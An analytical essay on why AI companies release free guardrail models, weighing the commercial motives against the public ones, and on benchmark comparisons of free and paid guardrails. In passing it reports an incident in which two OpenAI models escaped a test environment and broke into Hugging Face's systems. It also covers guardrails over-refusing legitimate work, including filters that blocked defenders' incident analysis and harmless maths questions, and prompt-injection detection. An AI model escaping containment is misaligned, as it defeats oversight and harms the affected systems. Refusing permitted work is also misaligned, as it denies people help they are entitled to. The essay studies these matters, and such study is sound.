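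- If developers release guardrails to sell complements, most releases should come from companies that earn money on model access, chips, consulting or something else that guardrail users buy. These companies should also keep their guardrails up to date, since a stale one stops holding prices down. A company that mainly wants good publicity can get most of it from the announcement.
- A developer with a profitable guardrail product should give away less than one without, and should trim its free version if it starts selling a paid one.
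- Companies that sell models have reason to make a free guardrail work best with their own, whereas a chip-maker has reason to support everybody's.
- In the squeeze that Farrell and Katz describe, vendors cut their prices even for customers who never adopt the free model, and the developer is glad to help better paid guardrails connect to its products. A developer that wanted the guardrail market for itself would make connecting harder.
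- Commoditization should push the price of basic classification down towards the cost of computing, while consoles, support and contracts hold their value. High switching costs would instead leave old customers paying much the same as before, with new customers paying less or nothing.
- If lost revenue is the main effect on vendors, those with the smallest lead over the free models should close or sell themselves first, perhaps while still improving their products. If savings on fixed costs matter more, new vendors should appear, many of them using free weights.
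- The inverted-U theory implies that after a strong free release, vendors roughly level with it do more research and vendors well behind it do less, which widens the gap between them. A fall in research at both would suggest that lost profits are the main cause.
- Crowding out means that other groups do less public robustness research when a developer does more, and return to it when the developer stops. If free weights mainly serve as research material, the number of papers should grow, and many should attack or extend the free models.
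- Where the weakest defence decides the outcome, most of the improvement should come from companies that previously had no guardrail at all.

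## Why developers say they give guardrails away, and what their conduct suggests

Companies explain why they give guardrails away in launch announcements, which are partly advertising. Meta or OpenAI would not write in a launch post that it hoped to push down the price of another company's product, so the absence of such a statement is little evidence about motive. A stated reason can also be sincere without being the reason the company funded the project. The researchers who build a guardrail may want a safer internet, while the executives who fund them may want to sell chips. A company's conduct after the announcement is better evidence, because updates and support cost money, though most conduct fits more than one motive.

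### Meta's level playing field

Meta released Llama Guard as part of its Purple Llama project. At the launch, Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers trying to deploy AI responsibly. It also hoped to standardize how developers build and use safety tools, and expected collaboration on safety to build trust in the people who develop with open models.

Levelling the playing field benefits small developers, who got a tool that few of them could have afforded to train. Standardizing serves Meta more directly, because whoever supplies the standard tool has a large say in what counts as harmful. Meta worked towards standardization from the start, arranging for Papers With Code and HELM, two projects that publish comparisons of AI models, to include Purple Llama's cybersecurity tests.

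Trust also mattered to Meta commercially, since it had released Llama 2 five months earlier and people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times. A company that rents out a model can run a guardrail on its own servers, but one that gives away the weights relies on users to install their own, so giving them one is a sensible precaution. Meta also presented its cybersecurity tools as a way to address risks named in the White House's commitments on responsible AI, which suggests it had officials in mind as well as developers.

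Llama was free, so cheaper guardrails could not help Meta charge more for it. Meta earned its money from advertising. Its partners in the project, such as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA, profited more directly when somebody deployed Llama, because they sell computing power or the chips behind it.

### Guardrails after Llama

In April 2026 Meta stopped giving away its main model. Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, was proprietary, and Fortune (2026) reported that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that with Muse Spark 1.1 Meta began charging outside developers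 for access to its models for the first time.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. It has kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

Meta does not seem to have followed any of these releases with a new Llama Guard or Prompt Guard. In late August 2026, its documentation, including the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, still offered the April 2025 versions, next to links to the Muse models.

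Two of Meta's model cards show the change. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes the Llama 4 card, in which Meta recommends adding guardrails, explains why they matter, and names the ones it provides: Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and a code scanner called Code Shield. The Muse Glimmer card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces on its *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, has almost the same recommendation and explanation but omits the sentence naming Meta's guardrails. Meta adds that it tested Glimmer with "those safeguards" for filtering inputs and outputs, though it has not named any. Its list of the files released with Glimmer contains no guardrail model.

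Meta has instead put more of the protection inside the models. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta gave the model extra safety training so that it would stay safe without the guardrails on Meta's own services. Glimmer was trained to resist prompt injection, but attackers still succeeded 28.4% of the time on the model card's test of attacks on agents. Someone building an email agent on Glimmer would still have a use for an updated Prompt Guard.

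It is a little early to conclude that Meta has given up on guardrails. Llama Guard came out five months after Llama 2, and Muse Glimmer is not yet four months old. But Meta released Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 in the same month as Llama 4, so by then it was apparently planning its models and guardrails together, which it has not done with Muse.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that Meta gave guardrails away to help sell its models. It released them while its models were free, when a cheap guardrail could not raise its revenue from those models. Since it began selling access, it has released none. One explanation is that a company hosting its own model also runs its own guardrails, so its paying customers have less need of a separate one. This explanation fits Muse Spark 1.1 but not Muse Spark Open, which other companies host.

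Meta may no longer need to supply the guardrail itself, because anyone who runs Muse Spark Open can download Granite Guardian or NVIDIA's Nemotron model for free. Meta, which once supplied everyone else, would then be free-riding on other companies' guardrails. Lerner and Tirole expected this kind of free-riding to limit corporate subsidies for open-source projects.

Guardrails were a fairly cheap by-product of making Llama models, and Meta may have stopped making them simply because nobody had that job after it handed its models over to a new lab that started again from scratch. NVIDIA's page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes how Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down an existing model, Llama 4 Scout. Many of Scout's layers contain one block that processes every token and sixteen specialist blocks that each handle only some tokens. Meta removed the specialist blocks, kept the shared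 one, and taught the resulting model to moderate without further pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training.

Whichever explanation is right, the gap is evidence against public benefit being Meta's main motive. Attackers kept finding new wordings after Meta changed its strategy, and people who had installed Prompt Guard needed updates as much as before.

### OpenAI and ROOST

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that develops free software for online safety teams. OpenAI called the release a research preview and said its purpose was to get feedback from researchers and safety specialists. It also said it was making a method it uses in its own products available to anyone.

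The nonprofit ROOST made larger claims in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, which describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that can never be withdrawn. This is true of the weights, which people have already downloaded under the Apache licence, but OpenAI has no obligation to maintain the model. ROOST also wrote that the public could now study a moderation model "currently used" in OpenAI's products, whereas OpenAI described an open version of an approach it had developed internally. OpenAI's description is safer to rely on, so a flaw that researchers find in gpt-oss-safeguard may not exist in the system that protects ChatGPT.

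OpenAI has made some effort to collect the feedback it asked for. SafetyKit, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. ROOST set up a forum, the ROOST Model Community, for people who use open models in moderation, and ran a hackathon with OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face that December. At a later hackathon on child safety, OpenAI helped companies test both gpt-oss-safeguard and its hosted moderation service, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). The forum is no longer limited to OpenAI's model, since Musubi, a content-moderation company, has added its own small policy-reading classifier, as Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak announced in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (2026). What OpenAI did with the feedback is less clear, because no second version of gpt-oss-safeguard seems to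 have appeared in the thirteen months since.

*OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune within a week of the release, reported that some people suspected OpenAI of a less flattering motive, which was to reduce an advantage of its rival Anthropic. Businesses had been choosing Anthropic's Claude models partly because they believed Claude had stronger guardrails. By giving developers customizable guardrails like Anthropic's, OpenAI could make Claude's seem less special. Nolan cited figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which put Anthropic's share of business use of language models at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%. For coding, the shares were 42% and 21%.

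This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nolan doesn't name anyone who holds the view, and although the market shares show that OpenAI had a reason to compete, it would have had that reason whatever its motive for the release. gpt-oss-safeguard is also poorly suited to winning customers from Anthropic, because they can put it around Claude as easily as around an OpenAI model. OpenAI's examples were a gaming forum that wants to sort posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. These are jobs for a platform's moderation team, and they have little to do with which company's chatbot a bank or insurer buys. gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow, which makes it a strange thing to offer businesses that want a safe live assistant. Better guardrails inside OpenAI's paid models would have been a more direct way to attract them.

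### IBM and NVIDIA

IBM sells consulting, an AI platform called watsonx, and software called watsonx.governance that companies use to monitor their AI systems and document the risks. Anyone can download Granite Guardian, its free guardrail model, and customers can also get it through watsonx, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM trained the model around the AI Risk Atlas, its own catalogue of AI risks. A company that already sorts its problems into IBM's categories has slightly less to change if it later buys IBM's governance software. The free model could plausibly lead to sales this way, though IBM doesn't publish how many customers follow that path.

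IBM designed Granite Guardian to work with any language model, open or proprietary. This makes sense for a company that earns money by helping customers manage models from different suppliers, but it would be a mistake if the aim were to sell Granite, IBM's own family of models.

NVIDIA's interest is simpler. It sells processors and enterprise licences that add support for its software, and an application needs more processing with a guardrail than without one. NVIDIA therefore gains even if the customer uses another company's guardrail. Its free toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, can call commercial guardrail services, and its platform offers Meta's Llama Guard 4 alongside the Nemotron models that do a similar job. This conduct is consistent with regarding guardrails as complements to its processors. NVIDIA has also kept its guardrails up to date, releasing one new model in August 2025 and another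 in June 2026.

### Google, Alibaba and Mistral AI

Google released ShieldGemma to accompany Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but hasn't released a new version since March 2025. It also sells Model Armor, a hosted guardrail service. This fits the theory, since a company with a paid guardrail has a reason to neglect its free one. But Meta has no paid guardrail to protect and has gone almost as long without releasing a new version of Llama Guard, so Google's inactivity is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

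Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and Qwen3Guard, and sells cloud computing to people who want to run them. Releasing them under the Apache licence suits that business, because start-ups that build on the models may later need somewhere to host their products.

When Mistral AI introduced Shieldstral, it argued that the developers of every product that includes a language model have to decide what it should allow, and that the right decisions depend on the product. The company sells a platform for building AI applications, a service that trains custom models, and computing infrastructure. Many of its large customers are banks and manufacturers, and some of them will want to keep data on their own machines. A guardrail they can run on those machines removes one obstacle to buying Mistral's paid products.

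### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, to develop and share open tools for securing software and AI agents. At the time, the Trump administration was considering whether to restrict access to open-weight models. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at the start. By October, the list in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* had more than 120. Members include Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, as well as Cisco, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. The last three sell protection for AI systems, so they evidently don't see the alliance as an attack on their business.

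Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the alliance at its launch and were still missing from the October list, as were Meta and Alibaba. Of the seven developers with well-known free guardrail models, only NVIDIA, IBM and Mistral AI belong. Muncaster found no clear explanation for the absences at the launch. OpenAI may have stayed out from embarrassment, because the alliance's main example was an incident a few days earlier in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Alibaba may have felt unwelcome in a project that NVIDIA described as a choice for "the United States and its partners".

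The alliance's best argument for open models is this incident, in which guardrails produced too many false positives. When Hugging Face's staff asked proprietary AI tools to help analyse the attack, the tools' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and used it to examine more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

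Few of the contributions are guardrails. NVIDIA offered models, data and a research framework for making agents easier to test and audit. HPE works on a system that gives software agents verifiable identities. Hugging Face has offered a safe file format for model weights, and IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches. Microsoft's tool looks for exploitable bugs. SpaceXAI published the code of its coding agent and promised to open the weights of its Grok models. Some of these projects began years before the alliance.

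Shieldstral, the clearest contribution of a guardrail model, came out on August 4, eight days after the alliance launched. Mistral AI announced it in its role as an inaugural member. Eight days is too short to plan, train and test a model on 54 million samples, so membership can't be the reason Mistral AI built Shieldstral, though it may have affected how the company presented it.

NVIDIA is open about its political aim. It asks policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and argues that blanket restrictions would leave a few closed providers with too much power. Such restrictions would also lose NVIDIA business, because open models let thousands of companies run AI on their own processors. Its argument and its commercial interest favor the same policy, so there is no need to guess at a hidden motive. The motives of the other members, which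 include DoorDash and Visa, are harder to read, and adding their names to the list probably required very little of them.

The critics Muncaster quotes have different complaints. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, thinks many such initiatives are attempts to set industry standards before governments legislate. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 doubts that the tools can do what the alliance hopes, because anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, is more sympathetic but wants the leading developers to join, and wants agreed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond its task. Moody's objection is the most serious for guardrails. A free guardrail protects an honest operator from malicious users and web pages, but it doesn't stop a malicious operator, the person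 governments worry about when they consider restricting open weights. The alliance replies that closed models don't stop determined attackers either. That is true, but it doesn't show that guardrails make open weights safer when the operator is malicious.

### What developers keep back

Anthropic has not released the weights of its constitutional classifiers, the small models that check Claude's messages against a written set of rules. Nolan describes them as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Some customers choose Claude for its reputation for safety, so a good guardrail that comes only with Claude gives them a reason to buy it. Anthropic would lose part of that advantage by releasing the classifiers, and it has no open-weight models that need protecting.

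OpenAI has kept Safety Reasoner for its own use. In the public tests OpenAI reported, its free model, gpt-oss-safeguard, matched Safety Reasoner on one moderation dataset and came slightly behind on another. The system around Safety Reasoner may matter more than the model itself. Fast classifiers select content for it, and OpenAI gives it detailed categories for deciding how to respond. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power on this kind of reasoning. A start-up that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard has to write its own policies, build its own filters and pay for its own computing.

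Meta also relies on safeguards that it hasn't shared. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before it applied safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable afterwards. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta relied on safeguards again for Muse Wonder. Llama Guard 4 has a category for indiscriminate weapons, but Meta evidently wanted more protection than that for its strongest models.

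OpenAI's newest guardrail is free to use, but OpenAI did not publish its weights. OpenAI announced the classifier, which detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones, on November 16, 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Approved organizations send images to OpenAI's servers through its API. To be approved, an organization must be able to review what the classifier flags and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. ROOST's free review software, Coop, lets organizations do both, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

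OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of which showed abuse. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19%. Human reviewers would check about half as many images to find about as many abusive ones.

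OpenAI has good reasons to host this classifier instead of releasing it. Someone with the weights could privately test which abusive images escape detection, and hosting lets OpenAI refuse or cut off a user. But a hosted classifier lacks the permanence that ROOST praised in gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI can start charging or close the service at any time. A platform that drops a paid detector for this one depends on OpenAI to keep it free and available.

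### Which motives fit the evidence

Developers haven't tied their free guardrails closely to their own models, which suggests that they didn't release them mainly to sell those models. Meta recommended Llama Guard for "Llama models or other LLMs", IBM built Granite Guardian for any model, and the classifiers from OpenAI and Mistral AI can classify text from any source. This openness suits companies that sell chips, cloud computing or consulting, since they can profit whichever model the customer picks. It suits OpenAI less well, because Anthropic's customers can use gpt-oss-safeguard without paying OpenAI.

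Developers' wish to make open-weight models acceptable to governments is better documented. On the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a long essay asking the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Yet Meta released no guardrail model with Glimmer, though this was the obvious time to offer one if it thought free guardrails were an important part of its case to regulators. In 2023 it apparently thought they were important, or at least helpful, but by 2026 it was relying on safety training and its own risk assessments.

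A developer had a better chance of setting the standard list of harms in 2023 than it does now. The first Llama Guard came with Meta's categories, and developers who didn't want to write their own could adopt them. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist whom Nolan quotes, worried that gpt-oss-safeguard would similarly lead industry to institutionalize OpenAI's view of safety. But the model classifies content using a policy the operator supplies, which makes it an odd choice for a company that wants everyone to use its categories, and ROOST promoted it on the grounds that organizations could apply their own. Thickstun's worry still has some force, because OpenAI's training influences how the model applies a word such as "harassment" when the operator's policy doesn't define it. IBM, with its Risk Atlas, has more to gain from a shared set of categories than OpenAI does.

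Feedback is a weak motive for publishing weights. When someone runs a guardrail on their own servers, the developer doesn't see the messages or the mistakes, and learns only what users report. A company that mainly wanted data would offer a free hosted service and watch how people used it. OpenAI already offers one, so it didn't need gpt-oss-safeguard to collect that data. Publishing the weights does bring in a different kind of feedback, from researchers who examine or alter the model itself.

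Reputation is the hardest motive to rule out, because a free guardrail costs a large developer little and nearly always earns praise. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that people had received gpt-oss-safeguard well, partly because it looked like a gift to the community. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) also praised the company for publishing detailed test results for its child-safety classifier, in a field where vendors have disclosed very little. Camille François, a co-author, is ROOST's founding president, so the praise wasn't entirely independent. But the published results included the classifier's weaker performance on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, which a company that only wanted good publicity might have left out.

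That classifier is also the best evidence that public benefit is a motive. OpenAI pays to run it and to vet applicants, and organizations can use it without buying anything. OpenAI needs such a detector for its own products, so it couldn't have avoided much of the development cost, but it chose to share the result. In its guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI also recommends Google's free classifier and Safer, the detection service sold by the nonprofit Thorn. A company trying to take over the market for child-safety detection would be unlikely to send developers to two of the alternatives.

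## Benchmark tests of free and paid guardrails

A free guardrail can take sales from a paid one only if customers think it works well enough. Researchers have tested the free models many times, but seldom alongside paid ones. The few direct comparisons suggest that paying for a guardrail doesn't guarantee a better one, and that general-purpose language models often beat both kinds.

### Fourteen free models on one dataset

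*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), from the AI company Domyn, is one of the largest comparisons of free models. It tested 14 models on 79,331 English prompts from four public datasets. Of these prompts, 43,393 were unsafe, with harms ranging from violence and threats to profanity and health misinformation. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 4, which is three times as large, caught 33%, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

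The researchers ranked the models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. They also give each model's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, which together with recall implies a false positive rate. Qwen3Guard caught 36,437 unsafe prompts with a precision of 68.79%, so it must have flagged 52,968 prompts in all, of which 16,531 were safe. The dataset has 35,938 safe prompts, so Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 46% of them.

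The table repeats this calculation for the main free models and for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen3Guard appears twice, once in strict mode and once in loose mode.

| Model | Size | Recall | Precision | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31.2% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33.2% |
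| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 4B | 46.8% | 89.1% | 6.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7.2% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first on the strict setting and would have ranked tenth on the loose one. Even on the loose setting, it caught more harmful text than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, and flagged less harmless text than any of them. Its lead over the NVIDIA and IBM models is less clear because they caught less but also raised fewer false alarms.

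The test by Harsh and colleagues doesn't establish that larger models are worse. They describe an inverse correlation between size and performance, but their coefficient is slightly positive, at 0.21, and far from statistically significant. Two large models did badly, which is a good reason not to choose a guardrail by its size.

The labels are a bigger problem. All the safe prompts and almost three quarters of the unsafe ones came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset whose toxicity scores come from another automated classifier, Perspective API. Prompts from it were labeled unsafe if they scored above 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would have made 90.6% of all the samples unsafe, and a threshold of 0.7 only 24.5%. The ranking of the leading models didn't change with the threshold, but Qwen3Guard's precision ranged from 96.5% down to 33.8%. Much of its 46% false positive rate may therefore reflect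 a difference between the two classifiers in how toxic a sentence has to be to count as harmful.

A guardrail can also score badly because its developer's policy differs from the benchmark's. Llama Guard 4 caught about 81% of the violent prompts and 12% of the profane ones, and Meta's list of harms has no category for profanity. A bank might not mind customers swearing at its chatbot. gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy it receives, so its score depends heavily on the policy the testers wrote.

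*GuardBench*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is broader, with 40 datasets and tests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research, IBM's models took six of the top ten places when the public leaderboard opened, and the best four scored 85% or 86%. NVIDIA and Meta models took the other four places, with scores between 76% and 82%. IBM chose to publicise the benchmark but didn't run it. The order also depends on the dataset. In the Domyn test, NVIDIA's model beat IBM's on both recall and overall accuracy.

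### What a lower false positive rate is worth

More than half of the prompts in the Domyn test were unsafe, whereas a shop's assistant might receive one harmful message in a thousand. This matters a great deal for precision. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1,000 of a million messages (0.1%) are harmful, a guardrail with a recall of 84% catches 840 of them and misses 160. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Only 840 of its 50,790 alarms are correct, a precision of about 1.7%.

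With a false positive rate of 1% and the same recall, the company gets 9,990 false alarms, 39,960 fewer. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends one minute on each alarm, each alarm costs 50 cents, and the better guardrail saves $19,980 per million messages. The company could afford to pay about two cents more per message, far more than the computing for a free model costs. A company that automatically blocks flagged messages saves no reviewing time, but it blocks about 40,000 fewer harmless messages.

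Better recall is worth less to most companies than fewer false alarms. Raising recall from 84% to 90% would catch another 60 messages, which would save as much as reducing false alarms only if each missed message cost the company $333. A missed message could plausibly cost that much on a service that children use, but is unlikely to at a shop where the typical harmful message is an obscene joke.

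The operator of a free model can also reduce its false positive rate to 1% by raising the threshold, though this lowers recall. A vendor therefore has to offer a lower false positive rate at the same recall. Otherwise, customers are paying for something they could do themselves by changing the threshold.

### Tests of free and paid products together

Direct comparisons are scarce. The most informative is *BELLS-O* (2026), which tested the commercial product Lakera Guard, on its default settings, alongside the free toolkit LLM Guard, Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models and 14 general-purpose language models. One part of the test used harmful and harmless prompts built from one, two, or three or more attack techniques. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful prompts that the system flagged, then the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

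| System | One technique | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (paid) | 95.9% / 88.3% | 99.1% / 95.9% | 99.9% / 99.7% |
| LLM Guard (free) | 58.9% / 51.7% | 64.1% / 58.4% | 78.8% / 76.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M (free) | 39.7% / 44.1% | 52.3% / 46.4% | 63.8% / 61.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M (free) | 26.1% / 32.4% | 41.3% / 46.2% | 57.1% / 64.9% |
| Median general-purpose model | 85.3% / 2.8% | 88.6% / 5.6% | 88.5% / 23.2% |

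Lakera Guard, a paid product, caught far more harmful prompts than the free tools, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. With one technique, it was only 7.6 percentage points more likely to flag a harmful prompt than a harmless one, hardly better than the 7.2-point difference for the free LLM Guard. The smaller Prompt Guard flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones at every level.

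These figures are a little unfair to the specialised tools. Prompt Guard is meant to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, whatever the subject, so it is arguably correct to flag a harmless request phrased as an attack. The same may be true of Lakera Guard. Honest customers rarely write such prompts, and an operator might be glad to block them all. The 88.3% therefore does not show how often Lakera Guard would interrupt an ordinary conversation. But all four tools were almost no help in separating dangerous requests from harmless ones.

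*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, covers 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It includes free models from Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute, as well as several from NVIDIA itself. The only hosted service it names is OpenAI's moderation service, which is also free. The results can therefore help someone choose between downloading a free guardrail and using a free hosted one, but not between free and paid guardrails.

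Artificial Analysis averaged the three datasets equally so that the largest, with 5,083 prompts, didn't decide the result. It also published every instruction it gave the models. One dataset consists of real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic, and another has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, which help expose false alarms. The headline measure is F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Artificial Analysis says it worked independently of NVIDIA, and concludes that no guardrail is best for every use. It tested only users' prompts, so the results don't cover replies. The speed comparison is also uneven, because Artificial Analysis timed the free models on its own powerful processors and OpenAI's service over the internet.

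Some academic tests also compare free and paid guardrails. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrails, including services from Microsoft and Amazon. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) used Southeast Asian languages and included Lakera Guard and services from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Both tests were complicated by the fact that commercial services often don't return a probability. Microsoft's service returns a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's a whole number from 0 to 3, and Lakera's one of five verbal levels. *SEA-SafeguardBench* converted all of these to a scale from 0 to 1, while *Poly-Guard* dropped the measures that need a probability. These coarse scores also limit how finely customers can adjust a threshold, and a downloaded model usually gives them more control.

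Providers' categories of harm don't match either. *LionGuard 2* (2025) had to map each provider's categories onto its own to compare them, and Microsoft's service had no equivalent for several. In one set of results, whether Amazon's or Microsoft's paid service did better depended on the category. Amazon's scored 71.2 and Microsoft's 24.5 in one category, while Amazon's scored 24.6 and Microsoft's 65.7 in another.

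Benchmark tests that cover both free and paid guardrails are rare, partly because of vendors' contracts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten free models and left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Anyone can publish the faults of a free model, so free models probably look worse in the literature, relative to paid ones, than they would if researchers could examine both equally closely.

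The best numbers on paid guardrails alone come from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing protection for AI systems and so gains if customers distrust what comes with their cloud. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the guardrails built into three large cloud platforms, which it didn't name. The researchers set every filter to its strictest level, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones from a public collection.

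| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

The third platform blocked two more malicious prompts than the second, but also 125 more harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. In a million harmless messages, the second platform's rate of 0.6% would mean about 6,000 false alarms and the third's rate of 13.1% about 131,000, so the number of false alarms can vary widely between paid guardrails. Unit 42 finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the platforms may have improved since.

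The filters on replies caught only two harmful replies on the first platform, one on the second and none on the third, often because the language model had already refused the request. A guardrail's value therefore depends on how well the underlying model behaves, and a customer might credit the filter with some protection that comes from the model's own training.

### General-purpose models as classifiers

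In the *BELLS-O* results, ordinary language models were by far the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. An earlier test from the same line of work, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), covered 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. It also found that capable general models given a very simple instruction consistently outperformed specialised guardrails, and it concluded that none of the five products it tested was good enough for high-stakes use.

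General models do perform poorly on some kinds of prompts. *BELLS-O* reports results for nine groups of prompts, and in one of them the median general model caught only 10.1% of the harmful ones. LLM Guard caught all of them, but only because it flagged every prompt in the group. General models are also slower than small classifiers and cost more to run on every message, which is why most companies don't just use the best general model.

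Using a larger general-purpose model may not help much. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had 23 models, most of them general-purpose, score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents. Ray measured how often each model gave a malicious instruction a higher score than an ordinary one. The results ranged from 66% to 86%, with no clear relation to model size. No model was significantly better than Gemma 2 9B, a free Google model from 2024, which reached 81%. With only 132 instructions, the test would usually have missed differences smaller than about ten points, so larger models may well have a modest advantage.

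Decision models are a newer kind of product, meant to keep the flexibility of a general model while classifying quickly and at lower cost. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes examples from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI, and warns that many people leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits the task. The same mistake is common with guardrails. In October 2026 Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, compared its own guardrails with TypeSafe's Jev on safety, cost and speed. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) presents the choice as one between the flexibility of a language model acting as judge and the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails. Red Hat sells a platform for running AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in portability.

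AI developers could take business from guardrail vendors without releasing a guardrail at all. A customer who is unhappy with Llama Guard doesn't have to buy a specialist product, because the company probably already pays for a general model that it can use for the same check. The model's developer would earn money from each check.

### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

Free guardrail models do much worse on inputs that differ from their training data. Young wrote 145 new prompts, 135 of them harmful, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections.

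| Model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Part of the fall comes from how Young grouped the prompts. The public group contains 500 harmless prompts, which most of the models nearly always got right, while the new group contains hardly any. The results for harmful prompts alone can be worked out from Young's totals. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it did little or no worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard did much worse, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

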